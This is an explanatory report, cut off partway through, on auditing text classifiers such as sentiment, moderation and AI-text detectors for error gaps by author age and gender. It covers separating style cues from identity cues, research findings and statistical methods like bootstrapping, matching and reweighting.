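# Separating writing style from signs of age and gender when testing text classifiers for bias

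## What style cues, identity cues and error gaps are

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label or score to a text. Sentiment classifiers sort reviews into positive and negative, moderation classifiers mark posts as hateful, and detectors estimate whether a machine wrote an essay. A large language model is also a classifier when someone asks it for such a label or score. All classifiers make mistakes, and these may affect some writers more than others. To check for this, an auditor compares mistakes across author groups, which are the people who wrote the texts, grouped by age or gender, not the people mentioned in them.

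To count a classifier's errors, an auditor compares its output for each text with a reference label, the answer treated as correct. The text's author or an annotator who has read the text supplies this label. A yes-or-no classifier can make two kinds of error. Its false positive rate is the share of texts with a negative reference label that it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of texts with a positive reference label that it misses. The invented counts below describe a hate-speech classifier run on 1,000 posts by women and 1,000 by men.

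| Author group | Hateful, flagged | Hateful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 20% | 5% |
| Men | 160 | 40 | 80 | 720 | 20% | 10% |

An error gap is the difference between two author groups in the rate of one kind of error. Here the gap in false positives is five percentage points and the gap in false negatives is zero. The classifier flags men's harmless posts twice as often as women's but misses the same share of hateful posts from each group. The overall error shares (6.5% for women, 12% for men) make this pattern harder to see, partly because they also depend on how many hateful posts each group wrote.

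Error gaps can also run in opposite directions. In *The Authors Matter*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to detect whether a tweet mentions another user. They deliberately skewed the training data so that most of the men's tweets were positive examples and most of the women's were negative. On new tweets, the classifier's false positive rate was 23.9% for men and 12.3% for women, while its false negative rate was 13.1% for men and 23.0% for women. Averaging the two rates gives about 18% for each group, which hides both gaps.

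### Three things a sentence can carry

Since most classifiers receive only the text, the search for an explanation starts with the wording. An explicit style cue is a feature of the wording that someone can name and score without knowing the author, such as sentiment, tone or word choice. An implicit identity cue is a pattern in the writing that correlates with the author's age or gender but does not state it. Stated identity is age or gender given openly, by a word, a name, a pronoun or a user profile. This line from an imaginary product review has all three, with the stated identity in bold and the other cues in italics:

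> I'm a **grandmother** and this radio is *maybe* too quiet for the *shed*, but it's a *lovely* little thing, *isn't it*?

| Words | Stated identity | Explicit style cue | Implicit identity cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| grandmother | a woman; age only by implication | no | no |
| maybe | no | hedge (a word that softens a claim) | weakly female |
| shed | no | no | weakly older |
| lovely | no | positive sentiment, expressive adjective | weakly female |
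| isn't it | no | tag question | weakly female |

The table includes "shed" because Jansen, Sinclair and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Age-Related Linguistic Patterns in Dialogue*, found it among the fifteen expressions that best distinguished speakers over fifty in transcribed British conversation. The word has little or no tone, but it reflects a topic, and topic can point to an author's age or gender as well as style can. The other three italicised items belong in both of the right-hand columns, and this overlap is the main difficulty in separating the two kinds of cue.

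### Competing uses of "explicit" and "implicit"

The terms "explicit" and "implicit" have no settled meaning in this literature. Kang and Hovy (2021), in *Style is NOT a single variable*, use them to distinguish stylistic choices that "implicitly reflect" the author's characteristics from those that writers control explicitly for a social purpose, such as politeness. Their collection of fifteen styles includes age and gender alongside formality and sentiment. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, make a similar distinction between "intended" and "unintended" styles, but acknowledge that a few styles belong to both. Their distinction depends on the writer's intent, which is hard to establish from a text. An explicit style cue, as defined above, only has to be something one can name and score.

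Liu and colleagues instead use "explicit bias" for bias concerning the people a text mentions, as when a classifier does badly on texts containing the word "gay". Their "implicit bias" concerns the people who write the texts, as when "yup" and "goin" push a sentiment model towards the wrong answer. By this definition, every question about author groups falls under implicit bias, whether it involves tone or identity.

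In a third usage, a stated profile is explicit and a way of writing is implicit. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, call the name at the bottom of an e-mail an explicit gender cue and the writer's phrasing an implicit one, so "maybe" is an implicit cue in their terms but an explicit style cue in this report. In other works, the implicit cue is about someone other than the writer. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test of stereotyping in language models, uses phrases such as "has wrinkles" and "has beard" to hint at the age or gender of the people in its questions. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) examines letters in which researchers had replaced all names and gendered pronouns with female ones. Models still identified the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy, but the applicant did not write the letter.

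From here on "explicit" goes only with style and "implicit" only with the identity of the author, whichever words the original works chose.

### What linguists have found about gender

Much of the research goes back to the linguist Robin Lakoff, who proposed in 1973 that women speak more tentatively than men because they hold a subordinate place in society. Her evidence was thin, as she acknowledged. Leaper and Robnett (2011), in *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?*, pooled 29 later studies with 3,502 participants. They expressed each difference as Cohen's *d*, the distance between two groups' averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small by convention and 0.8 large. Women used more tentative language overall (*d* = 0.23), with differences of 0.38 for intensifiers ("so", "really"), 0.33 for expressions of uncertainty, 0.23 for tag questions and 0.15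 for hedges. At a *d* of 0.2 the two distributions overlap by about 85%, so a single "maybe" is very weak evidence of the speaker's gender. All 29 studies observed people talking face to face, so they bear only indirectly on writing.

The differences in writing look similar in size. *Gender Differences in Language Use* (2008), an analysis of over 14,000 text files from 70 studies, found that women used more words about psychological and social processes, and men used more about objects and impersonal topics. *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men* (Park, Yaden and colleagues, 2016) sorted the vocabulary of 52,401 Facebook users into 1,281 topics. The average difference was 0.12, and only five topics reached 0.5. Women wrote more about excitement, birthdays and family, and men wrote more about politics and competition. *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (Bamman,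 Eisenstein and Schnoebelen, 2012) found that women on Twitter used more pronouns, emoticons, "lol", "um" and stretched spellings such as "coooooool", while men used most swear words more often.

Weak cues can still predict gender well when a classifier combines many of them. Bamman and colleagues fitted a model that gives each of the 10,000 most frequent words a weight and sums the weights, and it identified users' gender correctly 88% of the time. The model had an average of more than 600 tweets per user, and a single post would provide far less evidence. Still, an auditor who removes hedges, or any other single cue, leaves many others from which a classifier could infer the author's gender.

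Studies disagree about how large the differences are. Van Koevering and Field write that women hedge at "substantially higher rates" than men, citing a few recent studies. The pooled estimate of 0.15 gives that claim little support, at least for speech. *Sexual Dimorphism in Language, and the Gender Shift Hypothesis of Homosexuality* reports much larger differences among heterosexual authors after controlling for the domain of writing, the year of publication and the author's age. The difference was 1.05 for articles ("a", "the"), which men used more, and 0.66 for personal pronouns, which women used more. Earlier estimates may have been too low because they mixed different kinds of text.

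Controls can also make a difference disappear. Bamman and colleagues describe a 2006 study of blogs in which Herring and Paolillo found the usual gender pattern. Women used more words that involve the reader, such as first- and second-person pronouns, and men used more informational words. But women wrote more diary blogs, and men wrote more blogs that link to outside content. Within each genre, the gender difference was no longer significant.

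Topic and audience matter in the same way. UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?* describes an e-mail experiment in which the researcher Palomares found no gender difference in tentativeness when people recommended a restaurant. Women became tentative when explaining how to change a flat tyre, especially if they believed a man would read the explanation. The same form can also serve different purposes. According to *Face Management and Negative Strengthening*, earlier studies found that men used tag questions such as "isn't it?" mainly to express uncertainty, while women tended to use them to keep a conversation going or to soften criticism. A tone score that treats every tag question as doubt would therefore misclassify many of the women's questions.

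The same cue can indicate different genders in different texts. Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024), in *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, found that adjectives were associated with female authors in a set of English online conversations and with male authors in the Spanish part of the same collection. Their best model predicted the gender of English bloggers with 79% accuracy when trained on blogs and 69% when trained on conversations. When trained on blogs and tested on conversations, its accuracy was 55%, where random guessing would give 50%. An auditor therefore can't assume that a published list of "female" or "male" words holds for the texts at hand.

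### Age, and the limits of the categories

Slang is a prominent cue to age. In the conversations Jansen and colleagues studied, "cool", "massive", "wanna" and "um" pointed to speakers aged 19 to 29, while "wonderful", "yes" and "you know" pointed to speakers over fifty. Their best model told the two groups apart 73% of the time from one utterance, and did worst on short ones. Utterances that both of their leading models got wrong averaged about six words, compared with more than thirteen for those both got right. For online writing, *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (2021) says that younger people use more chat language and refer to themselves more, while older people write more complex sentences. *Multimodal mental health analysis in social media* adds that older people use fewer "I" words, more "we" words and more positive emotion.

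These averages also depend on the task. *Testing associations between language use in descriptions of playfulness and age* reports that when German-speaking adults described playfulness, the older ones used more first-person singular words and wrote shorter sentences, both the reverse of the usual pattern.

Cues for age and gender also overlap. "Um" is associated with youth in Jansen and colleagues' data and with women in Bamman and colleagues'. "Love" and "cute" are on Jansen and colleagues' list for the young and in the Facebook topics that Park and colleagues found most typical of women. A classifier that reacts to "cute" might show a gap by age, gender or both, and an auditor who looks at one attribute at a time could attribute the gap to the wrong one.

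Most of these studies treat gender as binary, so they provide almost no evidence about non-binary writers, and many never asked the writers their gender. Bamman and colleagues inferred gender from first names using census records, although they criticised the binary as a starting point. When they grouped users by vocabulary instead, they found clusters made up mostly of one gender whose writing habits contradicted that gender's overall average. Troiano and colleagues similarly object that datasets record age as years since birth, whereas the way people write may depend more on their experience and stage of life.

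### From the author to the error

In the simplest causal model, a person's age or gender affects their topics and writing style. Topic and style together make up the text, and the text determines the classifier's output. If the classifier receives no name or profile, the author's group can affect the output only through the text. Style is then a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. An output is an error only if it differs from the reference label, so an error gap can also arise from how annotators judged the two groups' texts.

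Here, "affects" includes indirect effects, since status, audience and genre can all link a person's gender to their use of a word like "maybe". Leaper and Robnett discuss critics of Lakoff who argued that anyone in a weak position tends to speak tentatively, and that women do so more only where they more often hold such positions.

Suppose a sentiment classifier lowers a review's score because the review contains "maybe". Hedged praise may simply be weaker praise, in which case the classifier is right to respond to this style cue. Or the classifier may be treating the hedge as a stand-in for the author's gender, because women in the training data hedged more often and their reviews were more often negative. The word and the lowered score are the same in both cases. An auditor who compares only reviews with equal amounts of hedging removes both effects from the comparison and cannot tell which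 one was present.

Language models can use style as evidence of a writer's gender when asked. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) had GPT-4o classify reviews by gender. Its performance improved when the prompt encouraged it to treat emotional expression and textual style as evidence, and the gain came largely from cases in which the model cited them. Style and gender cues also overlap in rewriting, where changing a text's gender can change its sentiment. In one example collected by Troiano and colleagues, a system converted a restaurant review from "male" to "female". The new version dropped "very solid food" and described the place as a "cute spot" that was "making me very happy".

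A model can treat hedging as a sign of a writer's identity even when it points to the wrong one. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six language models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which came from a 17-year-old, a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and hedged, and ended "I am unsure if I am happy." Three of the models attributed it to one of the adults in 81% to 90% of trials, while another, Claude Fable 5, got it right in 33 of 36 trials. Lee used only three texts, which ran against stereotype by design, so the result can't show how common the mistake is.

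An audit may ask three questions, and each needs different evidence. The first is whether there is a gap. For the invented hate-speech classifier, the auditor can answer this by counting errors, given reliable reference labels and enough posts to distinguish a five-point gap from chance. The second is which features go with the gap. The auditor scores the posts for sentiment, tone and word choice, and might find that most of the harmless posts the classifier flagged contained swear words, which men used more. The third question, what caused the gap, is harder to answer. Even if swearing accounted for all five points arithmetically, the classifier might be reacting to swearing itself, to swearing as a sign of a male author, or to a topic that men write about more and that everybody swears about.

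## Measuring whether a classifier errs more on one group's writing

To check for an error gap, an auditor groups the texts by the author's age or gender, gives each text a reference label, counts the classifier's errors in each group and estimates how large a gap chance alone could produce. Choices at every step can enlarge, shrink or hide the gap.

### Sorting texts by author

Ideally, writers state their own age or gender. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, collected Reddit users' "flairs", the short tags that people display next to their names in a forum. Flairs in forums about generations gave years of birth, and flairs in forums such as r/AskMen gave gender. But users can lie, and a flair that reads "male" may refer to sex or to gender. The study also required at least 6,280 words of English comments from each user, so its results describe prolific, long-standing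 users and may not hold for occasional ones.

When writers don't state their gender, a researcher can try to infer it from their names. Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, did this for TripAdvisor reviewers of hotels and restaurants. He kept reviewers whose first name had at least four letters and belonged to one gender at least 90% of the time in the 1990 US census. The method was over 90% accurate, but it discarded about 70% of the data. It may have excluded younger reviewers more often, if they prefer pseudonyms, and it excluded many Sikhs, whose first names are often gender-neutral.

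Putting texts in the wrong group tends to shrink the measured gap, because each group then contains some of the other's texts. Suppose a moderation classifier wrongly flags 10% of men's harmless posts and 5% of women's, and the sample has equal numbers of each. If the auditor puts 10% of each group's posts in the wrong group, the measured rates are 9.5% and 5.5%, and the gap falls from five points to four. If 45% go in the wrong group, the gap falls to half a point. A 45% error rate is realistic, since Chen and colleagues had that rate when they trained a gender classifier on blogs and tested it on conversations.

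This arithmetic assumes that the sorting mistakes are independent of the classifier's errors, which may not be true when an auditor infers identity from the writing itself. Chen and colleagues found that their gender model's mistakes depended on topic. It was more likely to misclassify men as women if they wrote about shoes, handbags or furniture. An auditor who used such a model to sort writers would put these men's texts among the women's. The audit would then partly compare typically female topics with typically male ones, and any gap might have little to do with who wrote the texts.

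Age is even harder to infer. The same researchers' best model sorted authors into three age bands with 76% accuracy for blogs and 65% for conversations. When they trained it on one collection and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to 37% or 38%, close to what it would get by always guessing the most common band.

### Choosing the reference label

Most benchmarks for emotion classifiers use labels from annotators rather than from the people who wrote the texts. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, argue that this can hide a bias. Suppose a man feels miserable and writes "another day done", and an annotator marks the post as neutral. A classifier that also returns "neutral" counts as correct, although it has missed the emotion. If annotators misread men more often than women, an audit that relies on their labels can entirely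 miss a similar gap in the classifier's errors.

Authors' own labels avoid that problem, but they record what the person felt, which the text may not express at all. Some of the classifier's "errors" are therefore ones that no reader could have avoided. Thelwall's reference label was the star rating that each reviewer gave, which measures satisfaction with a hotel and only stands in for the sentiment of the review.

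The choice hardly arises for detectors of machine-written text, because either a person or a machine wrote each essay. The auditor only has to be sure where the texts came from.

### Counting errors and allowing for chance

Smirnov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A valence error is a positive label on a post whose author reported a negative emotion, or the reverse. A salience error is a neutral label on a post whose author reported any emotion. They calculate each rate only over posts the classifier labels correctly or gets wrong in that way. If a classifier labels 30 of 90 sad posts negative, 30 positive and 30 neutral, its valence error is 30 out of 60, or 50%. Its salience error is also 50%, and its total error is 67%. Two audits of the same classifier can therefore report quite different error rates for men's posts just because one leaves out the neutral labels.

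A gap measured on a sample is rarely exactly zero, even when the classifier does equally well on both groups. Auditors often allow for this with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample at random from the old one, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. They recalculate the gap and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these gaps gives a confidence interval. If the interval around a five-point gap runs from three to seven points, chance is an unlikely explanation, but an interval from minus two to twelve includes zero, so chance could easily have produced the gap.

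Resampling should draw authors, each with all their posts, because posts by one person resemble each other. A classifier may repeat the same mistake across one man's 400 sarcastic posts, and resampling individual posts would treat these as 400 independent pieces of evidence about men. If everyone wrote twelve posts and errors on posts by the same person correlated at only 0.1, the true standard error would still be about 45% larger than one calculated as if the posts were independent.

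Users in Smirnov and colleagues' data averaged about twelve posts each. The researchers calculated intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples but do not say whether they resampled posts or authors, and their significance tests treat posts as independent, though posts by the same person may not be. Thelwall avoided this problem by using only one review from each reviewer.

### Emotions in men's and women's posts

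The data came from TalkLife, a social network where people share how they feel and tag each post with a mood. Smirnov and colleagues chose 16 of the 64 mood tags and grouped them into five emotions (sadness, anger, fear, affection and happiness), then into positive and negative sentiment. Users had stated their gender in their profiles, but only "female" and "male" had enough posts to analyse. After removing very short and very long posts, the researchers had 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 people.

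The researchers preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis in advance. One hypothesis was that classifiers would err more on women's posts, because training data often under-represent women. The other was that they would err more on men's posts, because men report more difficulty describing their feelings. The preregistered part covered nine classifiers: six neural networks and three dictionaries, which score a text by looking up its words in a list.

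| Level of comparison | Comparisons | Valence error significantly higher for men | Significantly higher for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Five emotions | 45 | 43 | 0 |
| Sixteen mood tags | 144 | 115 | 0 |

To allow for the number of tests, the researchers used a stricter threshold for the emotions than for sentiment, and the strictest for the mood tags. Each tag also has fewer posts, so the 29 comparisons that missed the threshold don't show that the classifiers did equally well on men and women in those comparisons. The breakdown by tag rules out the explanation that men merely posted more often in moods that are hard to detect, because the overall gap would then have disappeared within each mood.

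Salience errors showed a larger gap in the same direction, although fewer classifiers can return a neutral label. In an exploratory test outside the preregistered plan, Smirnov and colleagues also tried nine language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and all made more errors of both kinds on men's posts. The models were small, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, because the researchers ran them on their own machines to protect users' privacy. The results therefore provide little evidence about the much larger commercial models now in use.

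Men and women may also use mood tags differently. If men more often tag a flat post "excited", or choose "furious" for milder irritation, the classifiers will make more errors on men's posts even if they identify the mood expressed in the text equally well for both genders. The study shows how often each gender used each tag but doesn't test whether men and women used the tags for the same feelings.

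A second dataset, enISEAR, partly addresses this. It contains 1,001 short texts in which writers of known gender described an event that had made them feel a given emotion. One recalled the disgust of reading that hunters had killed a famous lion. Writers were assigned the emotion, so they did not choose a tag themselves. Annotators then read each text with the emotion word removed and picked one of seven emotions. Their labels were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's texts and 23.6% of the time for women's.

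People who don't know the author's gender thus show a gap in the same direction as the classifiers, and a classifier trained on labels from such people could learn their errors. The statistical evidence for the gap in people's labels is weaker when each text counts only once. Counting all 5,005 labels separately, five per text, gives a *p*-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none) of 0.001. Using one majority label per text gives error rates of 23.4% and 18.2% and a *p*-value of 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

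### What a gap does to comparisons

Researchers often use emotion classifiers to compare how common a feeling is in two groups, or before and after some event. An error gap can create a difference where none exists. Smirnov and colleagues measure this with what they call the bias attribution factor. Let *e* be the classifier's error rate on women's posts and *e* + Δ its error rate on men's. If the same share of each group feels sad, the classifier finds a fraction 1 − *e* of the women's sad posts and 1 − (*e* + Δ) of the men's. The women's sadness then appears more common by

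*k* = (1 − *e*) / (1 − (*e* + Δ)) − 1.

Error rates of 20% for women and 25% for men would make sadness look 6.7% more common among women (0.80 / 0.75 − 1). The result depends on the level of error as well as the gap. At 60% and 65%, the same five-point gap would make sadness look 14.3% more common among women.

On TalkLife, the factor exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of classifier and mood tag, and it reached about 50% in the highest cases. Averaged over classifiers, it was 24% for "excited", 17% for "furious" and 16% for "lonely", but only 5% for "angry" and 4% for "annoyed". For comparison, research that Smirnov and colleagues cite found that expressions of sadness in the United States rose by 40% after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died.

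These figures probably overstate the distortion in a typical study. The formula compares an all-female group with an all-male one, and real samples seldom differ that much. With error rates of 20% and 25%, a rise in the share of women from 50% to 70% would make the feeling look only 1.3% more common. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If 30% of posts are sad and the classifier wrongly labels 10% of the others as sad, regardless of the writer's gender, the 6.7% difference shrinks to 5.1%. False alarms could also differ between men and women, which might widen or narrow the apparent difference.

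If a classifier finds a larger share of one gender's posts than of another's, an analyst who knows the authors' gender can correct the counts by dividing the number of posts found in each group by the share the classifier normally finds in that group. Thelwall proposed a similar correction in 2018. The correction works only if the error rates measured in one collection hold in the next, which an auditor would have to check.

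### Earlier evidence from reviews

Thelwall's two studies, both of TripAdvisor reviews by UK residents, had already found that sentiment was harder to detect in men's writing. One tested a program that relies on a list of sentiment words. In *Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (2018), Thelwall attributed the difficulty to men's sentiment being "less explicit", and he found no evidence that separate word lists for men and women would solve the problem.

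The other study trained classifiers to predict a review's star rating from its words, word pairs and word triples. Thelwall used equal numbers of reviews at each of the five ratings, so that more extreme ratings would not make one gender's reviews easier to classify. He trained classifiers on men's reviews, women's reviews or both, and tested each one separately on men's and women's reviews. For three-star hotels, with 4,000 training reviews, predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.775 to 0.78 for women's reviews and 0.745 to 0.76 for men's. Even the classifier trained only on men's reviews did better on women's.

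That last finding makes a shortage of men's writing in the training data an unlikely explanation, at least for these reviews. The pattern also held for four-star hotels, for all hotels together and for restaurants, with one small exception. But the difference in correlation is only about 0.02. Correlation also doesn't measure the direction of the errors, so the study can't show whether the classifier scored men's reviews as too negative, too positive or too neutral.

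Thelwall attributes the gap to how explicitly reviewers express sentiment. A woman who calls a hotel room "lovely" gives a classifier clearer evidence of her opinion than an equally pleased man who calls it "fine". If this fully explains the gap, it should disappear when men's and women's reviews express sentiment equally openly. Checking this requires adjusting for style, which neither study did.

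### Detectors of machine-written text

The gap against men in sentiment analysis does not appear in every kind of classifier. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, ran four detectors of machine-written text on about 4,000 school essays by girls and 4,000 by boys. People wrote all of the essays, so any essay that a detector labeled machine-written was a false positive.

| Detector | Girls' essays wrongly flagged | Boys' essays wrongly flagged | Boys' rate minus girls' |
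|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 16% | 15% | −1 point |
| E5 | 83% | 75% | −8 points |
| Radar | 34% | 36% | +2 points |
| ZipPy | 85% | 84% | −1 point |

Basu and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates. A rough calculation from the number of essays, assuming they are independent, gives a 95% interval of about two points either side of each gap. Only E5's gap is clearly more than chance. For the other three detectors, it is unclear from the data which group fares worse. The overall share of human essays flagged matters more here than the gap, since a detector that flags at least three-quarters of them is useless for judging students of either gender.

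Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, tested ten detectors on essays by 2,569 people, nearly all of them Asian learners of English, and on essays by 12 language models imitating those writers. In a simple comparison by sex, nine of the ten detectors showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy. Six were more accurate for men and three for women, but the differences were only 0.13 to 1.15 percentage points. For one detector, LLMDet, accuracy was 49.7% for women and 50.2% for men, with a *p*-value below 10⁻²³⁵.

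With enough observations, even a difference of half a point becomes significant, so a *p*-value that small doesn't show that the bias is serious. Here the test also overstated how much evidence there was. In a version that matched men and women on proficiency, academic field and language environment, most of the tests behaved as if they had well over 100,000 independent observations, although the whole dataset contains 66,794 texts, only 5,138 of them by people.

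When Li and Wan used a model that accounted for proficiency, field and language environment together, sex was not significant for any detector. The change is probably due in good part to the model treating the average for each combination of characteristics as one data point, which leaves far fewer data points. The added controls may not be the main reason, because the gaps had stayed almost the same size in the matched comparison.

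Differences by proficiency were much larger. For the detector GLTR, adjusted accuracy was 84% for the least proficient learners and 72% for native speakers, although there were only 73 native speakers. All these accuracy figures mix people's essays with the imitations, so they aren't error rates on men's and women's own writing. They still show why an auditor should report the size of a gap with an interval, and decide beforehand how large a gap would matter in use. A half-point gap may be harmless in a hotel's sentiment scores, but in accusations of cheating it would mean five more students accused in every thousand.

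### Age

There is less evidence on age than on gender. Smirnov and colleagues, Thelwall, and Li and Wan compared men with women but did not test for differences by age.

Basu and colleagues tested for age differences using about 5,000 blog posts from each of four age groups. Desklib wrongly flagged 8% of posts by teenagers, 12% by people in their twenties, 14% by people in their thirties and 20% by people in their forties. E5's rate rose from 45% for teenagers to 72% for people in their forties. Radar also flagged teenagers' posts least often, but its rate peaked for people in their twenties, and ZipPy's rate barely changed with age. These gaps are larger than most of the gender gaps, and for Desklib and E5 they are far too large to be due to chance if the posts are independent.

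The differences between age groups are still hard to attribute to age itself. The same collection also groups bloggers by occupation or field, and E5 wrongly flagged 49% of students' posts but 68% of those about law. Teenagers are more likely to be students, so the age gap could partly reflect what people of different ages write about. The oldest bloggers were 48, so the collection leaves out the older people whose writing may concern an auditor most.

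Wyss and Overdorf's Reddit study compared people born between 1968 and 1972 (Generation X) with people born between 1999 and 2003 (Generation Z). Its classifier picks the likely author of a text from a set of suspects, a task called authorship attribution. They trained it on about 5,000 words by each suspect and tested it on ten later comments. They found no significant difference between the generations in how often the classifier named the wrong author, but note that this doesn't establish that the two error rates are equal.

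Another of their results suggests that age may matter after all. They varied the number of Generation X members among the suspects and fitted a line to the classifier's accuracy. The slopes were between −0.01 and −0.02, which they took as a sign of little or no influence. But each slope is the change in accuracy per additional Generation X member, so with 16 suspects, a slope of −0.01 means that accuracy drops about 16 percentage points between a set with no Generation X members and a set made up entirely of them. Even if the unrounded slope was only −0.005, the drop would be eight points. In sets of the same size, the slope for gender rounded to zero.

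Wyss and Overdorf then removed the true author from the set of suspects, so every answer had to be wrong. With 16 suspects, the classifier attributed comments to someone of the author's own generation significantly more often than to someone of the other generation. It showed the same tendency for gender. A platform that used such a classifier to find the person behind a banned account could therefore wrongly accuse people who share that person's generation or gender more often than others, even though the ordinary error rates showed no significant gap between groups. With only four suspects, the tendency by age was significant for comments by Generation X but not for those by Generation Z.

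## Calculating how much of the gap goes with sentiment, tone and word choice

After measuring an error gap, an auditor checks how much of it goes with style. The auditor gives every text a style score, then compares the classifier's errors on similarly scored texts by men and women, or by older and younger people. Mistakes in the scoring carry over into the comparison.

### Scoring style

The simplest scorers are word lists. VADER, a popular one for sentiment, rates several thousand words, adjusts for negations and intensifiers, and combines the ratings into a score between −1 and 1. Smirnov and colleagues counted a score of 0.05 or more as positive, −0.05 or less as negative, and anything between as neutral. An auditor can trace such a score back to particular words. But if a man who has lost his job writes "well, that's me home by noon every day now", his post may contain no word on the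 list and so be scored as neutral.

Trained scorers learn from examples that people have labelled, for instance as formal or casual. They can respond to indirect wording but can also learn accidental patterns in the examples. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, had a language model rewrite Yelp reviews so that the higher a review's star rating, the more likely it was to be formal. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the ratings. It was right 61% of the time on new reviews with the same pattern, but only 42% of the time when the higher-rated reviews tended to be casual. The pattern was probably much stronger than in real reviews. Still, an auditor who used such a model to score sentiment would partly be scoring formality.

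Formulas need no training. The Flesch reading-ease score is 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word), with higher scores for easier texts. The score depends heavily on punctuation. If someone leaves out the full stop between two ten-word sentences, the formula counts them as one twenty-word sentence and the score drops by about ten points. Chat messages often lack full stops, so the formula can make them look harder to read than they are.

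Francis Heylighen and Jean-Marc Dewaele's formality formula adds the percentages of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles in a text and subtracts those of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. In at least some of the studies described earlier, articles are more common in men's writing and personal pronouns in women's, so the formula will tend to rate men's texts as more formal, even if readers notice no difference in tone. An auditor who adjusts for this score is therefore partly adjusting for gender.

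Human raters can recognise irony and understatement that word lists and formulas miss, but they are slow and expensive, and they may let a guess about the author's gender affect their ratings. They also make mistakes. The annotators of the enISEAR texts, for example, misread men's emotions more often than women's. Raters should at least not see the author's profile or the classifier's output, and several people should rate each text so that the auditor can check whether they agree.

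### Scorers that respond to topic

Style and topic are often correlated in a scorer's training examples. If the formal examples are mostly about politics and the casual ones mostly about family, a scorer can do well by recognising the topic. It would then rate a chatty post about an election as formal. Men write more about politics and women more about family, at least on Facebook, so the auditor would mistake a difference in topic for a gender difference in formality.

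Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how badly this can mislead. They used English translations of the Bible, which express the same content in different words, and trained a classifier to tell which of two translations a passage came from. They controlled how much content the translations shared by means of an overlap parameter,

α = 1 − *I*(*C*; *S*) / *H*(*S*).

Here *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and *I*(*C*; *S*) is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. At α = 0 the two translations supply entirely different passages, so the content alone identifies the translation. At α = 1 both supply the same passages, so only the wording can help identify it.

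A classifier trained at α = 0 was 94.9% accurate on new passages chosen the same way, but 55.3% accurate on passages chosen at α = 1, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained at α = 1 scored between 85.9% and 88.6% at every level of overlap. On an ordinary test, where the new texts resemble the training texts, the first classifier would have appeared better at judging style, even though it had learned mostly content.

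The experiment covers one model and one unusual kind of text, so the drop for a tone scorer on social media could be smaller or larger. An auditor can run a similar check by collecting pairs of texts that have the same content but different styles and seeing whether the scorer still scores them differently.

The sentiment scorers that Smirnov and colleagues tested also made more errors on men's posts. A post scored as neutral may therefore express strong feeling more often when the author is a man, and two posts with equal scores may not be equally emotional.

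### Comparing posts of the same style

The invented figures below describe a classifier that detects negative emotion. All the posts are by people who said they felt sad, so any post the classifier doesn't mark as negative is an error. Human raters sorted the posts into overt ones, which name the feeling, and understated ones, which leave the reader to infer it.

| Style | Share of men's posts | Share of women's posts | Men's error rate | Women's error rate |
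|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understated | 60% | 40% | 30% | 26% |
| Overt | 40% | 60% | 12% | 10% |
| All posts | 100% | 100% | 22.8% | 16.4% |

The classifier's error rate is 6.4 percentage points higher on men's posts than on women's. Part of this gap arises because men write more of the understated posts, on which the classifier does badly for everyone. But within each style, the classifier also does worse on men's posts.

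The auditor can adjust for style by matching each man's post with a woman's post of the same style. The error rates differ by four points in 60% of the pairs and by two points in the other 40%, so the average gap is 3.2 points.

Reweighting the posts gives the same figure. The auditor gives each of the women's understated posts a weight of 1.5 and each of their overt posts a weight of two-thirds, so that the women's mix of styles matches the men's. The women's error rate then rises to 19.6%, 3.2 points below the men's. If the auditor instead reweights the men's posts to match the women's mix, the gap is 2.8 points.

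An auditor can also fit a regression that predicts errors from gender and style together, and use the coefficient for gender as the adjusted gap. With equal numbers of posts by men and women, a simple linear regression gives 3.0 points here. But the coefficient depends on the share of posts by men, approaching 3.2 if very few are and 2.8 if nearly all are. *Average Gaps and Oaxaca–Blinder Decompositions* found a similar dependence in regression estimates of black–white gaps in wages and test scores. Two audits of the same classifier could therefore report different adjusted gaps just because one covers a platform with a larger share of male users.

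Matching becomes difficult when there are many cues. Ten yes-or-no cues allow 1,024 combinations, and some will occur only in posts by one gender. The auditor must then either drop the posts that have no match, which changes the population under study, or rely on a regression to estimate the classifier's errors for combinations that never appear in one group's posts.

### The Kitagawa decomposition

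Matching, reweighting and regression all produce an adjusted gap, while a decomposition divides the original gap into parts that add up to it. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955 to compare rates between populations. Two populations can have different death rates, for example, because one is older or because people of the same age die at different rates.

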